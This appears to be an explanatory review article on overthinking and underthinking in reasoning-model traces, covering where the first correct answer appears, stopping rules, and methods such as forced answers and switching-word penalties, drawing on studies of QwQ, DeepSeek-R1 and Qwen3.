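# Overthinking and the timing of first correct answers in reasoning-model traces

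## Reasoning traces, stopping rules and three explanations

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought, called a trace, before it gives its answer. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first such model to attract wide attention. Reasoning models have shown the clearest gains over ordinary language models on problems that take many steps, such as competition mathematics and programming.

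On easy problems, reasoning models often write the right answer early in the trace and then keep checking it, which researchers call overthinking. They also often abandon approaches that would have worked on hard problems, which is called underthinking. Researchers have several competing explanations for why a model stops when it does.

### Tokens, traces and the end of thinking

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words, digits or punctuation marks. At each position in its output, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model uses these probabilities to pick one token and adds it to the text, and the model then repeats the calculation for the next position.

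A reasoning model closes its trace with an end-of-thinking token. Everything before this token counts as thinking, and everything after it is the reply to the user. DeepSeek established this format for its R1 model by rewarding the model for putting its reasoning between an opening tag and a closing tag, as described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

A model's thinking ends when the software draws the end-of-thinking token, which has some probability at every position, or when the output hits a length limit that the developer or user has set. No separate part of the system decides that the model has thought enough. When researchers attribute a stopping rule to a model, they are summarizing what makes that token likely, and the model does not have to contain anything that looks like a rule.

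Traces have a fairly regular shape, at least in R1. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, found that the model first states the goal, then breaks the problem into parts and works towards an interim solution. After that it goes back over the problem, often several times, before it gives a final answer. Words such as "wait" and "alternatively" often mark these returns. (They call the whole chain a "thought" but add that they do not assume it resembles human thinking.)

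A candidate answer is any answer to the question, right or wrong, that appears in the trace. The first correct answer is the earliest point where the right answer appears. Reflection is the part of the trace after the first candidate answer, where the model checks or redoes its work.

### How developers train reasoning models

The central method is reinforcement learning on correct answers. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more probable. For R1-Zero, the purest version of this method, DeepSeek started from a base model that had only learned to predict text. It sampled 16 outputs for each question and scored each on whether the final answer was correct and whether the output followed the required format. Each output's weight in training was its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard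 deviation. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 are right, each right output gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The model then shifts towards whatever the four right outputs contained, including any checking they happened to do. DeepSeek put no constraint on the reasoning. Over the course of training, accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and responses grew longer.

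R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so for R1 DeepSeek added a round of supervised fine-tuning (training the model to reproduce example texts) before the reinforcement learning. Marjanović and colleagues note that these examples included R1-Zero traces that human annotators had corrected. DeepSeek then did another round of fine-tuning, on about 800,000 examples, and another of reinforcement learning. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes this combination of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as the dominant recipe.

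Distillation takes less compute. The developer trains one model, usually a smaller one, on traces that another model wrote. DeepSeek distilled R1 into models of 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, built on the open Qwen and Llama families, and much of the research on traces uses these because they fit on modest hardware. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), for example, analyses two of them, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. Distillation complicates any theory of stopping, because a distilled model learned where to end a trace by imitating a model that had learned it some other way.

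### Thirteen solutions to 2 plus 3

In the best-known example of overthinking, from *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked several models "what is the answer of 2 plus 3?" The response from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, contained 13 separate solutions, all with the answer 5. Chen and colleagues counted any part of a response that explicitly contains an answer as a solution.

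They then had another language model, GPT-4o, sort the thirteen solutions by method, which gave seven groups. QwQ stated the sum as a basic fact, broke the addition into smaller steps, and described counting objects. It then checked by subtraction, solved small equations, and converted the numbers to binary and to Roman numerals. Finally, it considered whether modular arithmetic or a programming language might change the result. Several of these methods appeared more than once. The first solution was already correct, and it ended 39 tokens into the 901-token response.

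Underthinking looks like the reverse. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a response by the same QwQ model to a hard mathematics problem about points satisfying two equations. The model began by correctly treating the equations as ellipses centred at (0,0) and (20,11), which Wang and colleagues judge sufficient to reach the answer. But it moved on to other approaches, going through 25 lines of thought in all. It generated roughly 7,270 more tokens and finished with a guess that its own working did not support. Across three test sets, Wang and colleagues found frequent switching of this kind more often in wrong responses than in right ones.

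The same model spent far too long on a trivial sum and abandoned a good idea too soon, so overthinking explains only half of its stopping behaviour.

Both labels also depend on hindsight, because the researcher can check the first candidate against an answer key and the model cannot. Continuing after a correct answer is therefore not an error in itself, and on a difficult problem it may be what a careful solver would do. It is hard to defend in the Roman numerals example. Studies also differ in what they count as overthinking. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) starts from a definition based on output length, which doesn't require a first correct answer. The narrower definition, continuing after reaching a correct answer, lets a researcher point to where the surplus begins in the trace.

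### Satisficing and optimal stopping

Research on when to stop searching is much older than language models, and two of its ideas recur in work on reasoning traces.

Herbert Simon gave the word satisficing its technical sense in "Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment", a 1956 article in *Psychological Review*. To satisfice is to stop at the first option that meets a set standard, called the acceptance threshold, without looking for the best one. Simon argued that an animal searching for food does not need to compute the best path through its surroundings, because simple means of perception and choice will keep it fed.

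Optimal stopping means stopping as soon as going on is no longer expected to bring a net gain. Someone selling a house faces this problem with every offer. Waiting may bring a better offer, but it costs another month of upkeep. The optimal seller accepts an offer if it is at least as good as what waiting is worth on average, after costs.

*State of Thought Enables Endogenous Reasoning* (2026) carries this comparison over to a reasoning model. At every step there is a value of stopping now and answering from the present state of the work, and a value of continuing. The optimal rule is to stop wherever

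$$V^{\text{stop}} \geq V^{\text{cont}}$$

and to go on everywhere else. A corollary follows directly. If another step is worth a lot in some states of the work and little in others, no fixed number of steps can be optimal, and the decision has to depend on how the work stands. For a model, the cost side of the comparison is the token price, the charge that a training reward or a stopping rule attaches to each further token of thinking. It may be zero.

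Satisficing and optimal stopping can be hard to tell apart from behavior alone. If the house seller knows the range of likely offers and every month of waiting costs the same, the best policy is a fixed minimum price, so an optimal seller behaves just like a satisficer who happened to pick that price. The two sellers behave differently when circumstances change, for instance when waiting becomes expensive and only the optimal seller lowers the minimum.

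This is why stopping patterns interest people who ask whether trained models maximize an objective or stop once a result is good enough. The two kinds of system may behave very differently when given more time or resources, and a trace is one of the few written records of how a model stops. But how a model stops on algebra problems is weak evidence of how it would pursue anything else.

### Three explanations

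The acceptance-threshold explanation is that a model keeps thinking until its confidence in its current answer reaches a fixed level, then ends the trace. On this view, repeated checks raise confidence to that level, and the model drops a line of thought that seems unlikely to raise confidence that far.

According to the learned-habit explanation, the model learned a checking routine in training and carries it out whether or not the problem requires it. The trace ends when the model has finished its usual checks, so the trace's length depends little on the model's confidence.

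The length explanation attributes overthinking to the training reward. If longer outputs received higher rewards on average, or if the reward did not penalize token use, training would have moved the end-of-thinking token later.

These explanations can overlap, since a reward that favours length could give a model a checking habit. But they make different predictions about what a model has worked out by the time it reaches its first correct answer, whether further thinking improves its answers, and how it responds to changes in its training or interference with its output as it writes.

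### Who can read the traces

Testing such predictions requires the whole trace, token by token, because a researcher has to find where the right answer first appears. Many experiments also cut the thinking off at a chosen point and make the model reply at once, which produces a forced answer. Both are straightforward with an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the trained parameters so that others can run it. That is a large part of why R1 became the standard subject. Marjanović and colleagues chose it because it was the first highly capable reasoning model with readable traces, and because DeepSeek had published the weights and the training procedure, though not the training data. OpenAI had released neither o1's chains of thought nor its training procedure.

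The main commercial developers still withhold raw traces. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a developer guide written around GPT-5.5, says that the company does not expose the raw reasoning tokens and offers a summary instead. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, which discusses the earlier o3 and o4-mini, gives safety as the reason. Anthropic's *Thinking* says that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Developers get either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, and Anthropic's recent models return the empty field by default. Google provides only summaries of Gemini's thoughts.

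Access to raw reasoning traces used to be wider. Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full thinking, but the Claude 4 models return summaries, according to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*. Google also hid Gemini's raw thoughts, and developers complained. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* quotes Logan Kilpatrick, a Google product manager, who called the change "purely cosmetic". OpenAI has moved the other way with its open-weight gpt-oss models, which expose the raw chain of thought, as its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains, but its hosted models do not.

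Outsiders can still see how many thinking tokens a hosted model used, because OpenAI and Google report the number with each response. In a sample response in OpenAI's guide, 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens are reasoning. The count doesn't show where in the reasoning the answer first appeared, and a summary written by another model is an unreliable way to locate it.

Most of what researchers know about stopping therefore comes from QwQ, R1, R1's distilled descendants and a few other open-weight models, and mostly from mathematics, where a program can check the answer. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* makes the same criticism of earlier work on overthinking. Patterns vary even among open models. When Marjanović and colleagues later ran some of their analyses on two newer ones, Qwen3 reasoned much as R1 does, but gpt-oss followed a very different pattern.

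## How early the first correct answer appears

To measure overthinking, researchers have to find where the correct answer first appears in the trace. They commonly either extract candidate answers from the text or cut the trace at many points and force an answer at each. A common variant of forcing finds where the forced answer first matches the model's final answer, and needs no answer key. These methods can place the answer at different points in the same trace, so the published percentages are only roughly comparable.

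### Reading answers out of the text

Chen and colleagues, whom later papers usually cite for the term overthinking, analyzed the text of the traces. They released their preprint in December 2024 and revised it in early 2025 to include R1. They used three sets of mathematics problems: ASDIV, with 2,305 elementary-school word problems; the GSM8K test set, with 1,319 grade-school problems that take a few steps of arithmetic; and MATH500, with 500 high-school competition problems at five levels of difficulty.

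Chen and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B to split each response from QwQ-32B-Preview and R1 into solutions. Most responses contained two to four solutions (76% to 80% of QwQ's, depending on the test set, and 59% to 63% of R1's). Among responses with a correct answer somewhere, the first solution contained it in more than 92% of cases, according to the preprint. Chen and colleagues' slides for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where the work was published, give the figure as more than 85% without explaining the change. The lower figure is safer to quote because it is later and goes with the published version.

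The first solution generally took up less than 60% of the response. On ASDIV, QwQ's first solution averaged 287 tokens, or 38.7% of the whole. To put a single number on this, Chen and colleagues defined outcome efficiency:

$$E = \frac{1}{N}\left(c_1\,\frac{f_1}{T_1} + c_2\,\frac{f_2}{T_2} + \cdots + c_N\,\frac{f_N}{T_N}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, $T_i$ is the length in tokens of the response to question $i$, and $f_i$ is the number of tokens the model needed to reach its first correct answer. The factor $c_i$ is 1 if any solution in the response is correct and 0 otherwise. For QwQ's response to "2 plus 3", $c$ is 1, $f$ is 39 and $T$ is 901, so the outcome efficiency is 39/901, or 4.3%. A question the model never gets right contributes zero, so the model would score 2.2% on a test set made up of the 2-plus-3 question and one such failure.

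These are the averages for the two reasoning models:

| Test set | Model | Accuracy | Solutions per response | Tokens per response | Outcome efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDIV | QwQ-32B-Preview | 96.9% | 3.5 | 742 | 41.9% |
| ASDIV | R1 | 97.1% | 4.5 | 845 | 45.9% |
| GSM8K | QwQ-32B-Preview | 94.8% | 3.1 | 773 | 50.7% |
| GSM8K | R1 | 96.4% | 4.3 | 1,056 | 48.9% |
| MATH500 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 93.0% | 3.2 | 2,408 | 52.3% |
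| MATH500 | R1 | 96.4% | 4.3 | 2,704 | 51.0% |

Outcome efficiency falls both when a model answers incorrectly and when it continues after its first correct answer. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an ordinary language model, writes a single solution, so its score on MATH500 is the same as its accuracy, 75.4%. That is higher than R1's 51.0%, even though Llama gets about a quarter of the problems wrong. Dividing each reasoning model's score by its accuracy gives a rough estimate for correct responses alone, in which 44% to 57% of the tokens come after the first correct answer. Some of those tokens are not thinking, because the total covers the whole response and R1 normally writes its solution out again for the user after the trace ends.

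Repeated solutions could still be useful if they introduced new methods, so Chen and colleagues also measured process efficiency, the share of tokens in solutions whose method had not yet appeared in the response. In the 2-plus-3 response, seven of the thirteen solutions used a new method, and they contain 323 of the 901 tokens, or 35.8%. Across the three test sets, the two models scored between 62% and 71%. The second solution was less likely than the third to introduce a new method. Chen and colleagues read the outputs and found that the second solution often rechecked the first by the same method, and the third then tried a different one.

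The surplus also varies between attempts at the same question. Chen and colleagues had QwQ answer each of a set of training problems ten times and discarded the wrong responses. The shortest responses had an average outcome efficiency of 69.8%, against 46.0% for the longest. (They later used this contrast to retrain the model.)

*Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (Huang, Xia et al., 2026) counts steps instead of tokens. Its ratio of the first correct step is the position of the step where the correct answer first appears, divided by the total number of steps, so a ratio of 1 means the answer first appeared in the last step. In the paper's worked example, the model has the answer after 500 tokens and writes another 452. The paper tests three small models on MATH500: a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, a further-trained version of it called DeepScaleR,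 and Qwen3-8B. All three wrote surplus steps in over half of the samples, and neither DeepScaleR's extra training nor Qwen3-8B's greater ability made much difference. But one extra step, such as a summary sentence, is enough to bring the ratio below 1, so the result shows that surplus steps are common but not how long the surplus is.

The first appearance of the correct answer in a trace is an imperfect guide to when the model has the answer. The model may be able to give the right answer well before it writes it down. The right number can also appear before the model has solved the problem, as a guess or as an intermediate quantity that happens to equal the answer, which is a real risk when the answer is a small number like 5.

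### Forcing an answer from part of the trace

Forced answers avoid the first of these problems. *The Evolution of Thought* (2025) explains why the method is possible. It treats a response to a prompt $x$ as a stretch of thinking $t$ followed by a reply $y$, with probability

$$P(y,t \mid x) = P(t \mid x)\,P(y \mid x,t).$$

The factor $P(y \mid x,t)$, the probability of the reply given the thinking, is defined even when the thinking is unfinished. An experimenter can therefore force an answer after the first $k$ steps and repeat this for many values of $k$ to plot accuracy against the amount of thinking. For a single question, the first correct answer appears at the smallest $k$ that gives a correct reply.

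This method also introduces errors. A model can finish the calculation in its reply, and the experimenter then credits the shortened trace with work it did not contain. *The Evolution of Thought* tracks the length of the reply along with its correctness, which helps to catch this. A forced answer may also be right by luck, or wrong only because the cut interrupted a calculation that the model would soon have finished. Since every cut requires another generation, researchers usually cut at step boundaries, so the position they report is only as precise as their steps. Across studies, those steps range from single paragraphs to whole attempts at the problem.

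### The model's own final answer

In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) make the model give an answer after each reasoning step. What they call the golden step is the earliest one whose answer matches the model's final answer, and they count everything after it as redundant. They tested three distilled R1 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on MATH500, the 2024 and 2025 AIME, OlympiadBench (olympiad problems in mathematics and science) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

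Depending on the model, 41% to 52% of the reasoning tokens came after the golden step. Most of the models had reached their final answer on half of the questions by the time the trace was 40% to 60% complete. The strongest model, Qwen3-30B, generated more than half its tokens after the golden step, so again the more capable models did not produce less surplus reasoning.

Min and colleagues describe the model as having "already committed" to its answer at the golden step, but the measurement does not establish that. The golden step is the first point where the model's answer matches its final one. A model could reach that answer early, switch to a different one, and return to it near the end, and all the work in between would count as redundant. On a four-option multiple-choice test such as GPQA, a blind guess also has a one-in-four chance of matching. Luck matters much less on AIME, where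 answers are whole numbers up to 999.

The final answer may also be wrong. The 7-billion-parameter distilled model got 43.3% on the 2025 AIME with its full traces, so on more than half of those questions the golden step is where it reached a wrong answer. Tokens after that point are not overthinking in the narrow sense, and the model might have needed more thinking. The 41–52% figure is best read as a measure of how early models settle on an answer, right or wrong. It is close to the share that Chen and colleagues' data imply for successful responses, but the two groups used different models, different definitions and mostly different problems, so the agreement is weaker support than it looks.

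### Explorers and late landers

Averages hide a lot of variation between traces. The TRACE analysis in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* follows the sequence of answers inside each one. Gemini 2.5 Pro splits the trace into complete, self-contained sub-thoughts that each contain an answer, then labels how each sub-thought relates to earlier ones. A sub-thought may verify the last answer, correct it, return to an earlier path, or start a new approach. The researchers draw a graph for every trace with one node per distinct answer, merge the graphs for similar questions, and drop rare nodes and links.

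Traces with at least three intermediate answers showed two patterns. In the Explorer pattern, the right answer can appear at almost any point, including early, and the model keeps trying alternatives and backtracking. In the Late Landing pattern, early answers are very rarely right, the model corrects itself step by step, and the right answer is usually the last new one, followed by a long run of verification. Qwen3-235B, the largest model in the analysis, was the only Explorer. The distilled 70-billion-parameter R1 model, Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-32B all showed the Late Landing pattern. The researchers attribute the pattern to the model more than to the question, but with only one Explorer, it is impossible to tell whether the cause is size, training or something else.

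Late Landing seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, who found that the first solution is nearly always correct. I think much of the difference comes from which traces each analysis keeps.

A trace with five distinct answers contains at least four wrong ones. Such traces come mostly from questions on which the first attempt failed, because a model that started with the right answer would have had to abandon it and give four others. Chen and colleagues' figure covers every response that contains a correct answer, and most of their problems were easy for the models.

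TRACE also forces answers, cutting traces after each sub-thought on a set of date-arithmetic questions that require counting over hundreds or thousands of days. Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose steadily and then levelled off, reaching 84.8% after eight sub-thoughts and 85.1% after nine. Qwen3-235B's accuracy was more erratic and peaked early, and was 63.3% after eight sub-thoughts and 62.1% after nine. The researchers use such curves to redefine overthinking as thinking that continues after the gain in performance per additional sub-thought has dropped below a chosen threshold. Under this definition, a check that raises accuracy enough is not overthinking. Because accuracy is averaged over many questions, the definition can locate a typical turning point for a model on a type of question, but not the first correct answer in a particular trace.

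### Easy and hard problems

Chen and colleagues concluded that models write more solutions on easier problems. The differences between test sets are small and don't fully fit this pattern. QwQ averaged 3.5 solutions on ASDIV, the easiest of the three sets, 3.1 on GSM8K, and 3.2 on MATH500, the hardest. The trend is clearer across the difficulty levels within MATH500. QwQ averaged 3.7 solutions per problem on levels 1 and 2 and 3.0 on levels 4 and 5, while R1 averaged 4.6 and 3.9. Both models still used more tokens as the problems got harder. On level 1, both had an outcome efficiency below 50%.

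In their slides, Chen and colleagues express the same finding as solution density, the number of solutions per 1,000 tokens. By the averages in the table above, QwQ's density falls from about 4.7 on ASDIV to 1.3 on MATH500. The raw counts are better evidence, because a solution to a competition problem takes longer to write than a solution to a school sum, which lowers the density. The counts for easy and hard problems differ by less than one solution per response.

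*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues, controls difficulty by changing the number of disks, checkers, blocks or people crossing a river in a puzzle. It compares reasoning models with ordinary counterparts, such as DeepSeek's R1 with V3. The ordinary models did as well or better on small puzzles, using fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but the accuracy of both fell to zero on large ones.

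Those accuracy results also bear on where the first correct answer appears in a trace. An ordinary model's answer is roughly what a reasoning model would give if it had to reply before thinking. Where that answer is already right, the whole trace is unnecessary. On mid-sized puzzles the model needs at least part of the trace to reach a correct answer, and on the largest it may never reach one.

TRACE makes a tighter version of this comparison by testing Qwen3-235B both with and without thinking. On the easiest of five levels of date arithmetic, thinking raised the model's accuracy from 95.9% to 99.4%. It raised accuracy from 32.2% to 52.5% on the third level and from 8.7% to 45.4% on the hardest, where the model produced about 3,000 words of thinking per question.

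*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose acknowledgements credit Claude Opus with "the bulk of the writing", disputes the collapse on large puzzles. It argues that the tests did not separate limits on output from limits on reasoning, that some of the puzzles were impossible, and that the length of a solution poorly indicates how hard it is to find. Length also affects measurements of where the first correct answer appears. The disk puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, takes $2^N - 1$ moves for $N$ disks, so ten disks need 1,023 moves, all of which follow from one simple rule. If the answer is the full list of moves, it has to end late in the output, even if the model worked out the rule early.

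*DyCon* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the number of tokens left before the end-of-thinking token as a proxy for how much of the problem is still unsolved at each step. The paper found that a linear model could predict a rescaled version of this number from the reasoning model's hidden states. But if around half of a trace comes after the first correct answer, as the measurements above suggest, the number reflects how much more the model will write, which on an easy problem can be very different from how much is left to solve.

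Tu and colleagues also had models rate the remaining difficulty after every step, from "almost solved" to "missing key insight". On level 5 problems from MATH500, the average rating fell over the trace, with fluctuations, in all four model families they tested. The average would fall gradually even if the rating in each trace dropped suddenly at the first correct answer, because that answer comes at a different point in each trace. The average therefore does not show whether the ratings respond to the first correct answer.

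### Stopping without an answer key

All these measurements use information that the model doesn't have while it is writing the trace. Chen and colleagues' method requires the answer key, and identifying the golden step requires the final answer, which exists only once the trace is over.

A model that always stopped at its first solution would save around half its tokens, but it would lose up to 8% of the questions it now gets right by the preprint's figure, or up to 15% by the slides' figure. Whether the savings justify the lost accuracy depends on the token price. A better rule would stop early only when the first solution is right, but it is hard to tell which ones are.

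Min and colleagues tested two obvious stopping rules on completed traces, using forced answers after each step. One rule stops when the model's confidence in its answer, calculated from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, exceeds 0.95. The other stops when three forced answers in a row are the same. Averaged over all models and tests, the confidence rule would first have stopped on a wrong answer in 44% of cases, and the repetition rule in 64%. Both error rates were lower on MATH500 (28% and 37%) than on the 2025 AIME (61% and 75%).

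Many of those traces would have ended in a wrong answer anyway, but the full trace went on to reach the right answer in 42% of the confidence rule's wrong stops and 55% of the repetition rule's. A model that is about to correct a wrong answer it has given three times in a row looks much like one that is overthinking.

The TRACE researchers identified the eighth sub-thought as the turning point by scoring forced answers against an answer key, so they also tried stopping after two consecutive verifications, which doesn't require a key. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 68.9%, while its average output fell from about 4,000 words to 1,874. Requiring three verifications brought accuracy back up to 80.2%, at 2,463 words. For Qwen3-235B, the two-verification rule halved the output and raised accuracy from 52.9% to 62.2%, because that model often abandoned correct answers. The researchers still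 needed the answer key to find out whether the rule helped or hurt each model.

*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) splits traces at the word "Alternatively" and takes an answer from the first step alone. The models went on to write roughly as many tokens when that answer was right as when it was wrong. The length of a continuation therefore doesn't show whether it was necessary, as judged by the answer key, though the model's hidden states might.

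## Switching away from a promising line of thought too soon

Rechecking a correct answer usually wastes only tokens, but abandoning a good idea halfway can keep a model from reaching the correct answer. In January 2025, Wang and colleagues at Tencent AI Lab and two Chinese universities named this early abandonment underthinking. Their main example is the QwQ response about the two ellipses.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) uses "underthinking" in a different sense, for reasoning that is abnormally short or missing, whereas the traces that concerned Wang and colleagues are very long.

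### Cutting traces into thoughts and judging them

Wang and colleagues tested QwQ-32B-Preview and R1 on the hardest level of MATH500, on GPQA-Diamond, and on the AIME. They read QwQ's responses by hand and collected expressions, such as "alternatively", that accompany a change of approach. They then used Llama-3.3-70B to find such expressions in every response and to classify whether each one marked a real change of approach. They counted the text between two real changes as one thought.

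Both models wrote more thoughts as MATH500 problems got harder. Chen and colleagues had found slightly fewer complete solutions on harder problems. The two results are consistent if models start more lines of thought on hard problems and finish fewer of them.

On AIME 2024, reasoning models used 225% more tokens in wrong responses than in right ones and switched thoughts 418% more often. Two ordinary language models, Qwen-Math-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, showed no significant difference in length between right and wrong responses.

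Wang and colleagues considered two possible reasons for the extra switching. A model might find a good strategy and fail to stick with it, or it might not understand the problem and try one useless approach after another. To distinguish these, they gave each thought to two judge models distilled from R1, with 70 billion and 32 billion parameters. The judges also received the problem and the correct answer, and were told to carry the thought through if it could lead to that answer and to rate their confidence out of 2. If at least one judge gave a 2, the thought counted as correct.

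By this test, over 70% of wrong responses contained at least one correct thought. In more than half of these responses, over 10% of the thoughts were correct. Many of the correct thoughts came near the beginning.

To check the judges, Wang and colleagues used the last thought from each of 90 QwQ responses to AIME problems. The judges classified 82.9% of the 35 correct thoughts and 81.8% of the 55 wrong ones properly, so they approved 10 wrong thoughts. An error rate of 18% per thought matters a great deal when a response has many thoughts. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false approval among $n$ useless thoughts would be

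$$1 - 0.818^{\,n},$$

which is 70% for six thoughts and 99% for 25. The judges' errors within one response are probably correlated, and their error rate on abandoned thoughts may be lower than in the check. Still, false approvals could account for much of the 70% figure.

The check was also easier than the real task, because a final thought normally states an answer that the judge can compare with the answer key. An abandoned thought often stops before reaching an answer, so the judge has to predict where it would have led.

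### The underthinking score

Wang and colleagues turned these judgments into a score for wrong responses:

$$U = \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{T_1 - S_1}{T_1} + \frac{T_2 - S_2}{T_2} + \cdots + \frac{T_N - S_N}{T_N}\right)$$

$N$ is the number of wrong responses, $T_i$ is the length of the $i$-th one in tokens, and $S_i$ is the number of tokens up to and including its first correct thought. In the ellipse example, the first thought is correct and ends at token 411 of 7,681. The score is (7,681 − 411)/7,681, or 0.946, so almost 95% of the response came after an idea that the judges considered sufficient. If a wrong response has no correct thought, $S_i$ equals $T_i$ and the response scores zero, because Wang and colleagues attribute that failure to a lack of understanding. A test set with one response of each kind would score 0.473.

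R1 was more accurate than QwQ on the hardest MATH500 problems and on GPQA-Diamond, but its failures looked more like underthinking. Its underthinking scores were 65.4% on MATH500 and 58.8% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 58.2% and 48.3% for QwQ. On AIME 2024, QwQ had the higher underthinking score, at 65.0% compared with 37.0% for R1. That set has only 30 problems, and R1 got 8 wrong and QwQ 16, so a few responses could have decided the comparison.

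If the judges wrongly approve just the first thought of a long response, its score jumps from 0 to nearly 1.

### Penalizing the words that mark a switch

Wang and colleagues then tried to make the models switch less without retraining them. Their method, TIP, subtracts a fixed amount $\alpha$ from the logits of switching words such as "alternatively". Logits are the scores a model converts into token probabilities, so the penalty makes these words less likely. It applies only to the first $\beta$ tokens of each thought, after which the model can switch freely.

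They set $\alpha$ to 3 and $\beta$ to 600 after trying a range of values with QwQ on the AIME problems of 2022 and 2023. Subtracting 3 from a logit divides the token's odds by $e^3$, or about 20. A switching word's chance of coming next would drop from 30% to about 2%.

They sampled 32 responses to each problem, with these results:

| Test set | Model | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Switching words without penalty | Switching words with penalty |
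|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, level 5 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 83.1% | 83.7% | 12.6 | 5.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | QwQ-32B-Preview | 57.6% | 59.1% | 21.1 | 7.3 |
| AIME 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 38.3% | 44.1% | 16.1 | 13.9 |
| AIME 2024 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 61.4% | 64.1% | 8.2 | 4.5 |
| AIME 2024 | R1 | 73.8% | 74.8% | 13.8 | 5.7 |

Accuracy rose in every row, which is some evidence that models switch too readily. But the largest gain, 5.8 points for QwQ on AIME 2024, came with the smallest cut in switching words, 14%. R1 cut its switching words by more than half and gained one point. The rows cover different models and problems, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that switching was the main cause of the errors. Prompting R1 to complete every idea lowered its accuracy slightly, to 72.4%.

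The penalty also lowered QwQ's underthinking score on AIME 2024, from 40.6 to 35.8. For this comparison, Wang and colleagues scored every correct response as zero, so the score falls whenever accuracy rises. Dividing each value by the share of wrong responses gives about 66 before the penalty and 64 after. In the responses that were still wrong, the text after the first correct thought made up about as large a share of the response as before.

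Another method from the same study, which samples several responses to a problem and keeps the shortest, did much better. With eight samples, R1's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 73.7% to 82.6%. All eight responses are to the same problem, so differences in difficulty between problems cannot explain why the shorter ones were more often right. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that correct traces contained fewer backtracks than wrong ones, and that those backtracks were longer in almost all cases. Neither result shows whether the switching or the mistake comes first. A model that makes a mistake early may then switch repeatedly because nothing works.

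### Could the same model have finished the thought?

The judges' verdicts show at most that some model could get from a thought to the right answer, not that QwQ or R1 could have. The judges were also given the answer, and Wang and colleagues did not test how they would judge the problem and answer without the thought. A judge that can solve the problem unaided may approve any thought that contains no mistake. Recognizing the equations as ellipses is a sound start, but the hard part of the problem may come later, and QwQ may have switched approaches because it could not find the next step.

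Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, found evidence for this second reading. They inserted the full reference solution, including the answer, into traces on AIME 2024 problems, worded as if the model had written it. The three models, two distilled from R1 and one trained by reinforcement learning, often wrote thousands more tokens, questioning or discarding the solution. On one problem, none of them confidently reached the right answer even with the solution in the trace. Persisting longer would not obviously help a model that cannot recognize a finished solution. The study is preliminary, though, and an inserted solution may fit badly with the reasoning around it.

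A better test has the original model finish its own work. An, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think Longer, Think Wisely*, ran a version of this test on two 1.5-billion-parameter models, using 5,000 problems from the MATH training set. For each problem on which all four sampled responses were wrong, they picked one response at random. They made the model answer ten times after each segment of the trace and looked for the earliest point at which all ten answers were right. Cutting the responses there and having the model conclude corrected 15.6% of the wrong responses for one model and 7.8% for the other.

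These shares are far below 70%, but the test is also much stricter, since the model had to answer at once instead of working the thought out. A model that gives the right answer ten times out of ten already has the answer, so the test detects cases where the model abandoned something closer to a result than to a promising idea.

In *SteadyThought*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a thought was promising by having the model finish it. They split traces into thoughts wherever a step opened with a phrase such as "another approach", or where the model was very uncertain about the next token on both sides of a step boundary. They then gave the model the question and one thought, without the rest of the trace, and had it continue to an answer while making words such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively" almost impossible to produce. If the answer was right, they kept the thought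 as promising.

Peng and colleagues obtained between 13,389 and 16,177 thoughts from each of four models, using 1,051 responses per model to olympiad-level problems. Only 11.6% to 13.8% of the thoughts passed, after overly long examples were also removed. They then had DeepSeek-V4-Pro assess a sample of the rejected thoughts using the reference solution, and it judged about 8% of them potentially viable. If it would also have approved the thoughts that passed, then more than a third of the thoughts it approved would be ones the original model had failed to finish. That estimate is rough, because banning a word as common as "but" may have spoiled some continuations that would otherwise have succeeded.

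SteadyThought therefore answers part of the objection by showing that models do sometimes leave thoughts they could have completed themselves. But the test has no control in which the model gets the question without the thought, so the model may not have needed the thought in some of the successful cases. Peng and colleagues also don't mention limiting the test to wrong responses, and a thought that already contained the right answer would easily pass. Some of their examples of underthinking may therefore be overthinking.

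### Getting models to persist selectively

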